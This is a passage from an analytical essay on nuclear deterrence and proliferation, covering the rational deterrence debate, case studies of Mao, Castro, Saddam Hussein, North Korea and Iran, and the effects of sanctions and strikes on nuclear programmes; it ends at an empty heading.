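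It is less clear whether any threat could have stopped Hamas. Its leaders' search for allies suggests that they worried about fighting Israel alone. They attacked anyway, without firm promises of help, and must have expected a devastating response. A few weeks after the attack, Ghazi Hamad, the official who had once asked for an apology, said that Hamas would repeat it and was proud to sacrifice martyrs. But he had reason to sound defiant by then, and most of the people who died in Gaza had no say in the decision to attack.

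Threatening even heavier retaliation would probably have made little difference. More soldiers at the fence might have persuaded Hamas that the assault would fail, but Israel had left few there, partly because it believed Hamas was deterred. Israel's threats may have delayed the assault by a year or more, but Hamas used that time better than Israel did.

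## Were leaders described as irrational in fact deterred?

Israeli officials misread Hamas because a deterred group can look the same as one that is waiting to attack. Historians have similar trouble with governments, because one that doesn't attack may have been deterred or may never have meant to attack. Crises leave more evidence, but the governments that start them are unusually hard to deter, since a rival that takes a threat seriously may never start one. Historians also often infer a leader's aims from his actions. If the only evidence that Saddam Hussein cared little about losses is that he invaded Kuwait, his indifference can't explain the invasion.

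### The dispute over rational deterrence

By the late 1980s, several political scientists had studied crises in detail and concluded that leaders often did not behave as deterrence theory predicted. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, defended the theory. They thought case studies were a good source of ideas but a badly biased test. A scholar who looks only at crises may wrongly conclude that threats do not work, just as a doctor who examined only vaccinated people who had fallen ill would conclude that the vaccine was useless. Achen and Snidal added that the theory requires only that leaders act as if they had calculated, so evidence that they panicked while deliberating does not refute it.

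Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that leaders sometimes made the calculations the theory describes and then did the opposite of what it predicted. In their view, leaders with a strong motive to act were prone to biases that made them ignore threats or react violently to them.

The two sides disagreed partly about what the theory means. If it means only that leaders do what they believe will turn out best, Achen and Snidal are right that few case studies can refute it. But a government can't predict which threats will work from that alone. It also needs assumptions about what a rival wants and believes, and Lebow and Stein found many cases in which the usual assumptions were wrong.

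Statistics did not settle how often deterrence works, because researchers disagreed about which cases to count. Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another. Success was more likely when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. They later revised the list to 58 crises and counted 34 successes. Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases in *Deterrence* and accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence, of which they judged at most two successful.

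Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Russett used the same definition of success as Lebow and Stein. But Huth and Russett inferred intentions from troop movements and public statements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents or other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack. Cases could also be hard to classify. Huth and Russett counted the 1948 Soviet blockade of West Berlin as a success for American deterrence, while an earlier study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure. Both classifications are defensible, since the Soviet Union cut the roads to the city but did not attack it.

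Fearon argues that the recoding itself lowered the success rate, because Lebow and Stein excluded cases in which the threats were not very credible, and threats made during a crisis tend to work in those cases. Suppose 100 governments consider challenging a defender. Eighty are opportunists who will back down if the defender threatens them, and 20 are determined enough to attack anyway. If the defender looks weak, all 100 challenge it, and its threats then stop 80 of them. If it looks strong, most of the opportunists never challenge it, so its threats fail against a larger share of those that do.

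| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 80 | 5 |
| Determined governments that start a crisis | 20 | 10 |
| Attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate of threats made in a crisis | 80% | 33% |

The strong defender suffers half as many attacks, yet its threats look much less effective.

Fearon finds this pattern in German decisions before the First World War. In the 1903 dispute over Venezuelan debts, Germany used gunboats, expecting the United States to stay out. When an American fleet gathered in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914, the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he backed Austria's ultimatum anyway. Russia's mobilisation convinced the Germans that it would fight but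 did not stop them, because they had already accepted that risk.

Later researchers tried to correct the data. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. *Practicing Coercion* reanalyses the old cases and finds that Lebow and Stein's own data support the theory's main hypotheses better than its defenders' data do. But we can't infer from these success rates how likely a particular leader is to give way. We can learn more about leaders with a reputation for irrationality from what they said in private and what they did when the danger was real.

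### Mao and the death of half of mankind

The Chinese leader Mao Zedong worked hard to seem unafraid of nuclear war. In a 1957 speech to foreign communists in Moscow (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*), he guessed that such a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people. Even if it killed half, he said, that "would not be that bad", because imperialism would disappear and the population would recover within a century.

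The rest of the speech was less alarming. Mao called the prospect very scary, and he was discussing what would happen if the West forced a war on the communist countries. He wanted fifteen years of peace, during which he hoped China would overtake Britain in steel production. He also admitted that China had only grenades and depended on Soviet nuclear weapons. In other remarks at the same conference, he called the world's reactionaries "paper tigers" but urged his listeners to take their enemies seriously. Because China had no bomb of its own, Mao had good reason to claim that nuclear weapons didn't frighten him, whether or not it was true.

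American officials worried about what Mao would do with nuclear weapons. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) report that President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable and explored ways to stop China from getting the bomb. In April 1963 the American military chiefs sent the defence secretary a list of options that ranged from propaganda and a blockade to air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought open force was unrealistic without Soviet help, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not cooperate. That October the journalist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy and his advisers, published an article called "The Madness of Mao Tse-tung".

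Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, disagreed with the alarmists. He predicted in 1963 that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He thought China wanted the bomb to deter an attack on its own territory, and would not use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. In a second study, finished in April 1964, Johnson considered air strikes and sabotage. He concluded that an attack might miss some sites, would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and could lead China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States did not interfere, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

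China's later conduct was much closer to Johnson's forecast than to Mao's speech. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A few months later, the journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao whether he still thought the bomb was a paper tiger, and Mao said that had been a figure of speech and of course the bomb could kill people. During the Vietnam War, China sent more than 300,000 engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam over several years, but it sent no infantry to fight American soldiers.

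Mao did take risks. In 1950 he sent an army to fight a nuclear power in Korea, and China suffered several hundred thousand casualties. In March 1969 his troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Over the next few months, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. China agreed to negotiate over the border, and in October its leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack.

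Mao's aims were therefore unusual in that he would accept losses that would have appalled most leaders if he thought his government would survive them. But he was careful when its survival was in danger, and the Soviet threat of 1969 seems to have worked. We know less about whether American threats worked, because Mao may never have wanted to fight the United States again and had little to gain from using his few nuclear weapons.

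### Castro and Khrushchev

Fidel Castro came closer than Mao to asking for a nuclear war. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and said the United States would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Americas.

On the night of 26 October, Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days, most likely an air strike. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them use nuclear weapons first. He said such an invasion would be the moment to remove that danger for ever, however terrible the solution.

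Khrushchev read this as a request for a first strike. On 28 October he announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and two days later he told Castro that his proposal would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro replied that he had proposed a Soviet strike only after the Americans had invaded Cuba and were attacking the Soviet troops there, not an unprovoked attack. He added that Cubans had known they would die in a nuclear war and had still not asked Khrushchev to remove the missiles.

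Castro held to this position for decades. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he told former American officials that he would have agreed to use nuclear weapons against an invasion, although he had been certain that Cuba would disappear. In 2010, when the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him about the letter, he said it had not been worth it.

Castro's aims were unusual in that he put a very high value on not surrendering. But his letter concerned an invasion that would have ended his government and probably his life, and a threat of nuclear destruction adds little for someone who expects to lose nearly everything anyway. He also had good reason to doubt that restraint would save him, because the United States had organised an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and had since tried to kill him. An American promise not to invade was therefore more useful than a larger threat, and Kennedy gave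 one, on certain conditions, as part of the settlement with Khrushchev.

Castro's willingness to die did not lead to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis because Khrushchev, who wanted to live, controlled the warheads. Kennedy had rightly directed his threat of retaliation at Khrushchev. When one member of an alliance controls the weapons, a rival has to deter that member and can rely on it to restrain the others.

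Restraining Cuba was not easy, however. On 27 October Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Either incident could have led to the invasion that Castro expected. The Soviet Union also had nearly a hundred shorter-range nuclear weapons on the island, which the Americans did not know about and so had not asked it to remove. After difficult talks with Castro in November, the Soviet government took these weapons home too. If it had given them to Cuba, the United States would have had to deter Castro himself.

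### Saddam Hussein in Kuwait

The war with Iran, which ended in 1988, left Iraq deep in debt. Saddam accused Kuwait, one of his creditors, of ruining Iraq by producing too much oil, and in July 1990 he moved troops to the border. On 25 July he summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the Iraqi transcript, he told her that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Glaspie said the United States took no position on the border dispute but wanted a peaceful settlement. Nobody told Saddam that the Americans would fight for Kuwait, and he invaded on 2 August. Fearon suggests the war that followed arguably arose from this failure to make a serious threat.

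American troops captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings when they occupied Baghdad in 2003. From these recordings, the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found that he had long believed the United States was plotting against him. He had learned in 1986 that it was secretly selling weapons to Iran while helping Iraq, and he came to think that Kuwait's oil policy was part of the same plot. If they are right, a threat alone in July 1990 might not have stopped him from invading Kuwait. He would also have needed to believe that the Americans would leave him alone if he did not invade.

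After the invasion, Saddam kept his army in Kuwait despite clear threats. The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw, and the United States sent more than half a million troops. Complying now meant publicly giving up a conquest rather than refraining from one, and he feared that a humiliating retreat would weaken him at home. He also thought that his army could survive the bombing and then kill enough Americans to make the United States settle. He badly misjudged the war but judged his own prospects better, and he stayed in power for another twelve years.

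A weak threat of retaliation best explains why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, and bad information and a fear of looking beaten best explain why he refused to leave. Neither explanation assumes that he was indifferent to survival. When he sent troops towards Kuwait again in October 1994, this time the Americans quickly sent reinforcements, and he pulled back within days.

### What Saddam did and did not do in 1991

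Six days before the deadline, the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if he used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oilfields or supported terrorism. Bush had privately decided against using nuclear weapons, but Baker deliberately left Aziz free to think the United States might use them.

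Saddam's forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and Iraqi agents attempted several bombings abroad. They did not use chemical weapons, although Iraq had killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with them in the 1980s. The letter warning Saddam against all three acts therefore seems to have failed to deter the first two and may have deterred the third.

Iraq also fired about 40 missiles with conventional warheads at Israel, which had threatened to retaliate. Aziz had told reporters in Geneva that Iraq would attack Israel if war began. Saddam wanted Israel to retaliate because he hoped Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia would then leave the coalition against him rather than fight on the same side as Israel. In the basic condition for deterrence, *c* was therefore negative, as it may be for a would-be martyr, but Saddam's reason was an ordinary political one. The Americans defeated the plan by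 persuading Israel not to respond.

Iraqi officials and outside analysts have given different reasons why Iraq did not use its chemical weapons. Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, who led the UN weapons inspectors, that Iraq had feared nuclear retaliation. Others think Saddam feared that the coalition would march on Baghdad if he used them. A third explanation is that chemical weapons would have achieved little on the battlefield, because coalition troops had protective equipment and the ground war lasted only about 100 hours. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that Iraq had not used them because the world would have thought the Iraqis mad.

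A recording from January 1991 supports some of these explanations more than others. Saddam told his advisers to have chemical and biological weapons ready, but to use them only in case of great necessity. He named cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia as targets. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that missile commanders had authority to fire these weapons if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. Saddam was therefore keeping the weapons to protect his government and deter his enemies from attacking it.

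The battlefield explanation may be right about why Iraqi troops in Kuwait did not use chemical weapons. It explains the missile attacks less well, since Iraq fired missiles at cities for weeks and had chemical warheads that fitted them, though these might not have worked well. Iraq most likely used only conventional warheads because it feared retaliation. We cannot tell whether Saddam was more afraid of American nuclear weapons, Israeli ones or an invasion.

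This fear probably depended on the coalition's limited aims. It had promised to free Kuwait, not to overthrow Saddam, so he still had his hold on power to lose. The threat over the oil wells was weaker because he was losing Kuwait anyway, and he may have doubted that the United States would extend the war over damaged property. If the United States had announced from the start that it would remove him, it would have had little left to threaten him with.

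### Could the United States have gone on deterring him?

In June 2002, President George W. Bush said that containment could not work against "unbalanced dictators" who might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. In *Sharpening the Blunt Tool*, Wolfley (2021) lists Saddam among the leaders whom critics of deterrence expected to risk their own survival for personal or ideological goals. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued more carefully that Saddam did not want to die but repeatedly talked himself into believing that dangerous plans would succeed. Pollack thought that if Saddam had nuclear weapons, he might invade a neighbour because he expected the Americans to be too frightened to intervene.

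In "An Unnecessary War", published two months before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued that Saddam Hussein could be deterred. He had attacked Iran in 1980, they wrote, because its new rulers were trying to overthrow him and it looked weak, and he had attacked Kuwait when he had no clear warning that the United States would fight. He had used chemical weapons against people who could not retaliate in kind, but not against the coalition in 1991. They also argued that he could not have used nuclear weapons for blackmail, because carrying out the threat would have meant his own destruction, and that he could not have been confident of giving them to al-Qaida without the Americans finding out.

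Later evidence supports their view that Saddam wanted to survive, but it is less reassuring about what he might have done short of nuclear war. Brands and Palkki quote recordings and records in which Saddam told officials in the late 1970s that an Arab bomb would stop Israel from using its own nuclear weapons, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to recover lost territory. The plan was dangerous, but it assumed that nuclear threats work. A leader with such a plan might be easy to deter from using a nuclear weapon but harder to deter from starting a conventional war.

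Pollack was right about Saddam's judgement. In the months before the 2003 invasion, Saddam thought that France and Russia would restrain the United States, and that the Americans would stop short of Baghdad as they had in 1991. Officials who knew better were often too frightened to tell him. On 17 March, Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country, and he refused. Bad information explains his refusal better than unusual aims do. Exile was also unattractive for a ruler with so many enemies, and he had little reason to trust any promise of safety.

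The war could not show whether threats would have restrained a nuclear-armed Saddam. American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. Saddam had given up the weapons under pressure but avoided proving it, partly because he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. Mearsheimer and Walt's case against the war was stronger than they knew, because the danger they thought the United States could manage did not yet exist.

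### Fitting the threat to the opponent

In a 2001 book, the American strategist Keith Payne criticised Cold War planners for assuming that any sensible leader would notice the nuclear balance, recognise American resolve and hold back. But a leader may discount or misunderstand even a very well-presented threat. Payne wanted governments to choose a threat only after finding out what the particular opponent's leaders value, how they see the dispute, how much risk they accept and whose advice they trust. He applied this approach to a possible crisis over Taiwan, in which Chinese leaders might run very large risks if they thought that losing the island would bring down their government.

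The American defence department adopted a similar idea in 2006, called "tailored deterrence", which Wolfley describes as a response to the fear of hostile states and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Participants at a later conference, whose proceedings appear in Air University's *Deterrence in the Twenty-first Century* (2010), thought that better knowledge of adversaries' cultures and aims could make fewer of them seem impossible to deter.

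Saddam's missile attack on Israel illustrates Payne's point. A planner who knew only that Israel could hurt Iraq would have expected the threat of retaliation to deter Saddam, but it gave him a reason to attack because he wanted Israel to retaliate. Castro required a different approach, because a heavier threat against Cuba would have confirmed what he already expected.

But Payne's advice is hard to follow. In 1964 the United States had satellites and spy planes over China, yet it wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to contain plutonium. A leader's beliefs are even harder to discover, and American analysts could not listen to recordings of most of Saddam's private meetings until the United States had overthrown him. Lebow goes further and argues that deterrence is so flawed as a strategy that reformulating the theory will not make it fit what leaders do.

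An analyst with enough facts about a leader's character can explain almost any decision afterwards. A profile is more convincing when the analyst uses it to make predictions, as Robert Johnson did. He gave less weight to Mao's talk about surviving nuclear war than to China's generally prudent military policy and its vulnerability to American weapons. A year before China's first nuclear test, he concluded that the bomb would make China more assertive politically but not reckless, and he was largely right.

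## Does the reason for seeking a weapon change what will stop it?

American officials in the early 1960s wanted to keep China from getting the bomb. After China tested one in 1964, they only had to keep China from using it, which proved much easier. A government risks destruction if it uses a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power, but only sanctions or an air raid if it builds one. Once it has the weapon, it may also have much less to fear from its rivals' threats.

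Suppose a government values its survival at 100. It thinks a foreign power has a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing it in the next ten years, and that a nuclear weapon would cut this to 5 per cent, so the weapon is worth 15. A rival threatens to bomb its nuclear sites, a loss the government puts at 40. If it sees an even chance of being bombed, the expected loss is 20, which is enough to deter it. But the threat may also convince the government that this rival means to overthrow it. If its estimate of the danger without a weapon rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the weapon is worth 35 and the government goes ahead. If a promise not to overthrow it instead lowered that estimate to 10 per cent, the weapon would be worth only 5, and even a 15 per cent chance of being bombed would deter it.

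This government wants the bomb only for safety. Others may want it for different reasons, and the same threat would affect them differently.

### Security, politics and prestige

Most officials and scholars once assumed that governments build nuclear weapons to meet a military threat they cannot counter any other way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this the security model. According to the model, each country's bomb led a rival to build its own, so the weapon spread from the United States to the Soviet Union, then to China, India and Pakistan. Sagan objects that historians often start with a decision to build a weapon and work backwards until they find a threat that "must" have caused it. Leaders' explanations don't show whether a threat was the real reason, because a leader who wanted the bomb to win votes would still say it was for national security.

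India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics as a motive for seeking the bomb. It held its first test ten years after China's, although American intelligence thought it could have been ready by 1968. During those years, scientists who wanted a bomb argued with officials who didn't. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the test of May 1974 after consulting a few advisers and scientists. Her defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister two days before. She was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test, but Sagan admits that nobody can prove her motive.

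France fits a third explanation, in which governments build the bomb because they think great powers ought to have one. The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954, before American and Soviet pressure forced France out of Suez in 1956, which is usually given as the reason it wanted its own weapon. West Germany and Italy faced the same Soviet army and relied on the same American promises, but did not build a bomb. Charles de Gaulle, who became president in 1959, wrote to a strategist that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

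Sagan also uses these explanations to account for governments that gave up their weapons or programmes. South Africa built six bombs and destroyed them in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk said the Soviet and Cuban threat had passed. But he had asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and his government burned the programme's records. Sagan suspects the government feared leaving the weapons to one led by the African National Congress. Argentina also fits the security model poorly. Its defeat by a nuclear power in 1982 should have made a bomb more attractive, yet the civilian governments that followed abandoned the programme.

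Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, defends the security model by arguing that security concerns shape domestic politics and norms. This is plausible for India, where few voters would have welcomed a bomb if China had not had one. But a government deciding what to threaten still has to know who inside the rival state wants the weapon, and why.

### What a threat does under each motive

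Threatening a government that seeks a weapon for safety can confirm the fear that started the programme, as in the example above. The threat needs to come with a believable promise that the danger will end if the government gives up the weapon.

If laboratories, officers or a political party keep a programme going because they benefit from it, threatening the whole country may help them, because they can accuse their opponents of siding with a foreign enemy. Sagan suggests targeting the coalition that supports the programme instead. For example, lenders could deduct the estimated cost of a nuclear programme from a country's loans, giving other ministries a reason to object. Foreign governments could also offer the scientists other work.

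If a leader wants the bomb for prestige, a public ultimatum makes defiance more attractive, because giving in would lose him the standing he wanted the bomb to provide. Pressure may still work if he can present compliance as respectable. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Public support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. The United States and its allies warned of economic consequences if Ukraine kept the weapons, and offered to help pay for removing them. Sagan thinks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, made giving them up easier to accept. Ukraine could say it was keeping an international commitment, and the most recent countries to seek the bomb were outcasts such as Iraq and North Korea.

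These remedies can conflict. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, and to use them first if necessary, may persuade the ally that it doesn't need its own. But the promise also shows every government seeking great-power status that great powers make nuclear threats.

Hymans (2006), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that leaders decide whether to build a bomb by weighing costs and benefits. Nobody can know how a bomb will change a country's position over several decades, so he thinks the decision depends on how a leader sees the nation. A few leaders, whom he calls oppositional nationalists, believe both that their nation's interests are starkly opposed to a rival's and that their nation is naturally the rival's equal or superior. In his studies of France, Australia, Argentina and India, he found that these leaders felt fear and pride together, and that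 the combination made them want the bomb. In a summary of his work published by Smith College, he gives the example of Atal Behari Vajpayee, who told his men that "there was no need for much thought" and ordered India's nuclear tests within weeks of becoming prime minister in 1998.

If Hymans is right, threatening such a leader adds to his fear without reducing his pride. A leader who is afraid but thinks his nation is weaker than its rival might instead look for a protector. Hymans measured leaders' views from their speeches, so his account is less circular than a profile written after the decision. But he studied only four countries, and none of them built its programme under the kind of pressure that North Korea and Iran have faced.

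### Sanctions that worked before anyone imposed them

Governments have often punished nuclear programmes with sanctions, and the programmes have usually continued. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading for the same reason as the record of threats made in crises. Since the late 1970s, American law has made the threat of sanctions credible, so leaders who depend on American trade or protection never start a programme. Those who start one have little American trade or protection to lose, so sanctions rarely stop them.

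Nearly a dozen countries began trying to build a nuclear bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have begun since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. To explain the decline, he used data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain.

South Korea and Taiwan had already started nuclear weapons programmes when the United States put pressure on them. In 1975 American officials warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan stopped similar work in 1977 and again in 1988, when a senior scientist defected to the United States with evidence about the programme.

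The main difficulty is that the United States was protecting these countries as well as threatening them. A South Korean president who gave up the bomb still had American troops between him and North Korea. We can't tell how well the threat of sanctions would have worked without this protection, which a rival of the United States can't expect. The NPT, which came into force in 1970, could also explain part of the decline. But it applied to dependent and independent countries alike, so it doesn't easily explain why dependent ones were more likely to abstain.

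Timing may also help explain why sanctions deter new programmes better than they stop existing ones, because a government a year from a bomb has already suffered much of the punishment.

### Bombing the programme

A government that cannot deter a programme may attack it. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. All the targeted countries had undemocratic governments, and many of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

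In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined when states attacked nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and they would accept serious consequences to prevent this.

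In some of Fuhrmann's own cases, the expected consequences of an attack did matter. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Such fears may therefore decide particular cases even if they make little difference on average. But the statistical result suggests that a government takes a risk if it tries to seem dangerously irrational, because a reputation for not fearing retaliation may frighten a rival into attacking before the weapon is ready.

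The best-known attack is Israel's bombing of Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources and interviews with the programme's scientists, judged the raid less favourably in 2011. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised effort to build one. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route was slower and harder, and the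 programme was badly run. But Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, and foreign intelligence agencies had missed much of it.

Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway, as his private remarks from the late 1970s show. Without the raid, he might later have taken a more direct route to one. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is stronger on what Iraq was doing in 1981 than on what it would have done if the raid hadn't happened. But it shows that destroying a reactor can delay one route to a bomb while making a government more determined to find another.

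Syria reacted differently after Israel destroyed its reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, before it was operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and no comparable reactor programme is known to have followed. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, pretend that nothing important had happened and probably made it easier for him not to retaliate. Assad also had less money and fewer scientists than Saddam, and after 2011 he was fighting a civil war.

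### North Korea

North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose, and China did not want it to collapse. In the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. It refused further inspections and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the North Korean nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Fuhrmann quotes William Perry, the defence secretary, saying that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it."

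The United States did not attack North Korea, whose artillery could hit Seoul and inflict terrible losses long before the country had a nuclear weapon. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, but neither side did everything it had promised. The promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began working on uranium enrichment. In January 2002 President George W. Bush described North Korea, Iraq and Iran as an "axis of evil", and in October American officials accused North Korea of cheating. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and had tested five more by September 2017, despite increasingly severe United Nations sanctions.

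North Korean officials have said that Iraq and Libya show what happens to governments that disarm. Libya gave up its nuclear equipment in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. These cases cannot explain why North Korea began its programme decades earlier, but they may help explain why later offers failed, because an American promise of safety became harder to believe. Prestige and domestic politics probably mattered too, since the ruling family presents the bomb as its great achievement. Miller and Vipin Narang have written about why most theories failed to account for North Korea's success, according to a contributor to ISSF, a forum that reviews research on international security.

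Threats have worked better at stopping North Korea from using its weapons. It has neither launched a nuclear attack nor invaded South Korea again, though it has used force on a smaller scale. In 2010, according to South Korea, a North Korean torpedo sank one of its warships and killed 46 sailors. Eight months later, North Korean artillery shelled an island and killed four people.

### Would Iran's rulers welcome destruction?

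In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that mutual assured destruction might attract Iran's leaders instead of restraining them. He argued that some of them believed the end of the world was near, and suggested that they might act on 22 August, a date with religious meaning, which then passed without incident. In 2009 Benjamin Netanyahu, about to return as Israel's prime minister, told a journalist that an apocalyptic cult must not control atomic bombs. If Iran's rulers held such apocalyptic beliefs, nobody could deter them from using a weapon, so there would be a strong case for attacking before they had one.

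Iran's conduct gives the claim little support. During the war with Iraq in the 1980s, its leaders praised martyrdom and sent teenage volunteers into minefields. But in July 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. In a letter that became public in 2006, he explained his decision by citing the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who had told him that Iran could not win for at least five years and would need vast quantities of new weapons.

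Similarly, American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran weighed benefits and drawbacks in its nuclear decisions, and that it had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003 because of international pressure.

Iran has also usually limited its retaliation.

| Attack on Iran or its allies | Iran's response |
|---|---|
| January 2020: the United States kills General Qassem Soleimani | Missiles at American bases in Iraq, after a warning; no Americans killed |
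| April 2024: Israel bombs an Iranian consular building in Damascus | About 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which had days to prepare |
| September 2024: Israel kills Hezbollah's leader and an Iranian general | Nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, with little warning |
| June 2025: Israel and the United States bomb Iran | Hundreds of missiles at Israel; a strike on an American base in Qatar, after a warning |

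The rulers seem to have wanted to answer each attack without provoking a much larger one. If they had wanted to die, they could have started a war with the United States on any of these occasions. Their responses became more severe over time, perhaps because the milder ones had not prevented further attacks.

Iran's restraint towards stronger enemies doesn't prove that it would be cautious if it had a bomb. It might give Hezbollah more support, for example, if it thought Israel would be afraid to respond. But the record suggests that threats could deter Iran's leaders from using a nuclear weapon, though not necessarily from acquiring one.

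### Sabotage and the 2015 agreement

Iran's enemies have used sabotage and assassination as well as threats. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer program called Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Assassins killed at least four people linked to the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work.

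Sabotage is at best deterrence by denial, and often it is only obstruction. It can work on people who do not fear punishment, but it leaves their reasons for wanting the weapon in place. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level until then and close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Sabotage may have delayed Iran by months or years over the whole period, but Iran used this attack as an occasion to move closer to a weapon.

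A 2015 agreement achieved more for a while. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and admitted more inspectors, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. Ricci (2026), in *What does Iran want from talks with the US?*, recounts that the United States withdrew in 2018 and that Iran then abandoned its commitments in retaliation. Iran waited about a year, then exceeded the limits in stages. The limits held only while Iran expected something in return, though supporters of pressure can fairly say that sanctions brought it into negotiations.

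By 2025 Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon but had not built one. That March, the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. A government might stay in this position to gain bargaining power and some protection with fewer drawbacks than testing a weapon. Stopping there is dangerous because rivals may be frightened enough to attack while the government still has no nuclear weapon to deter them.

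### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

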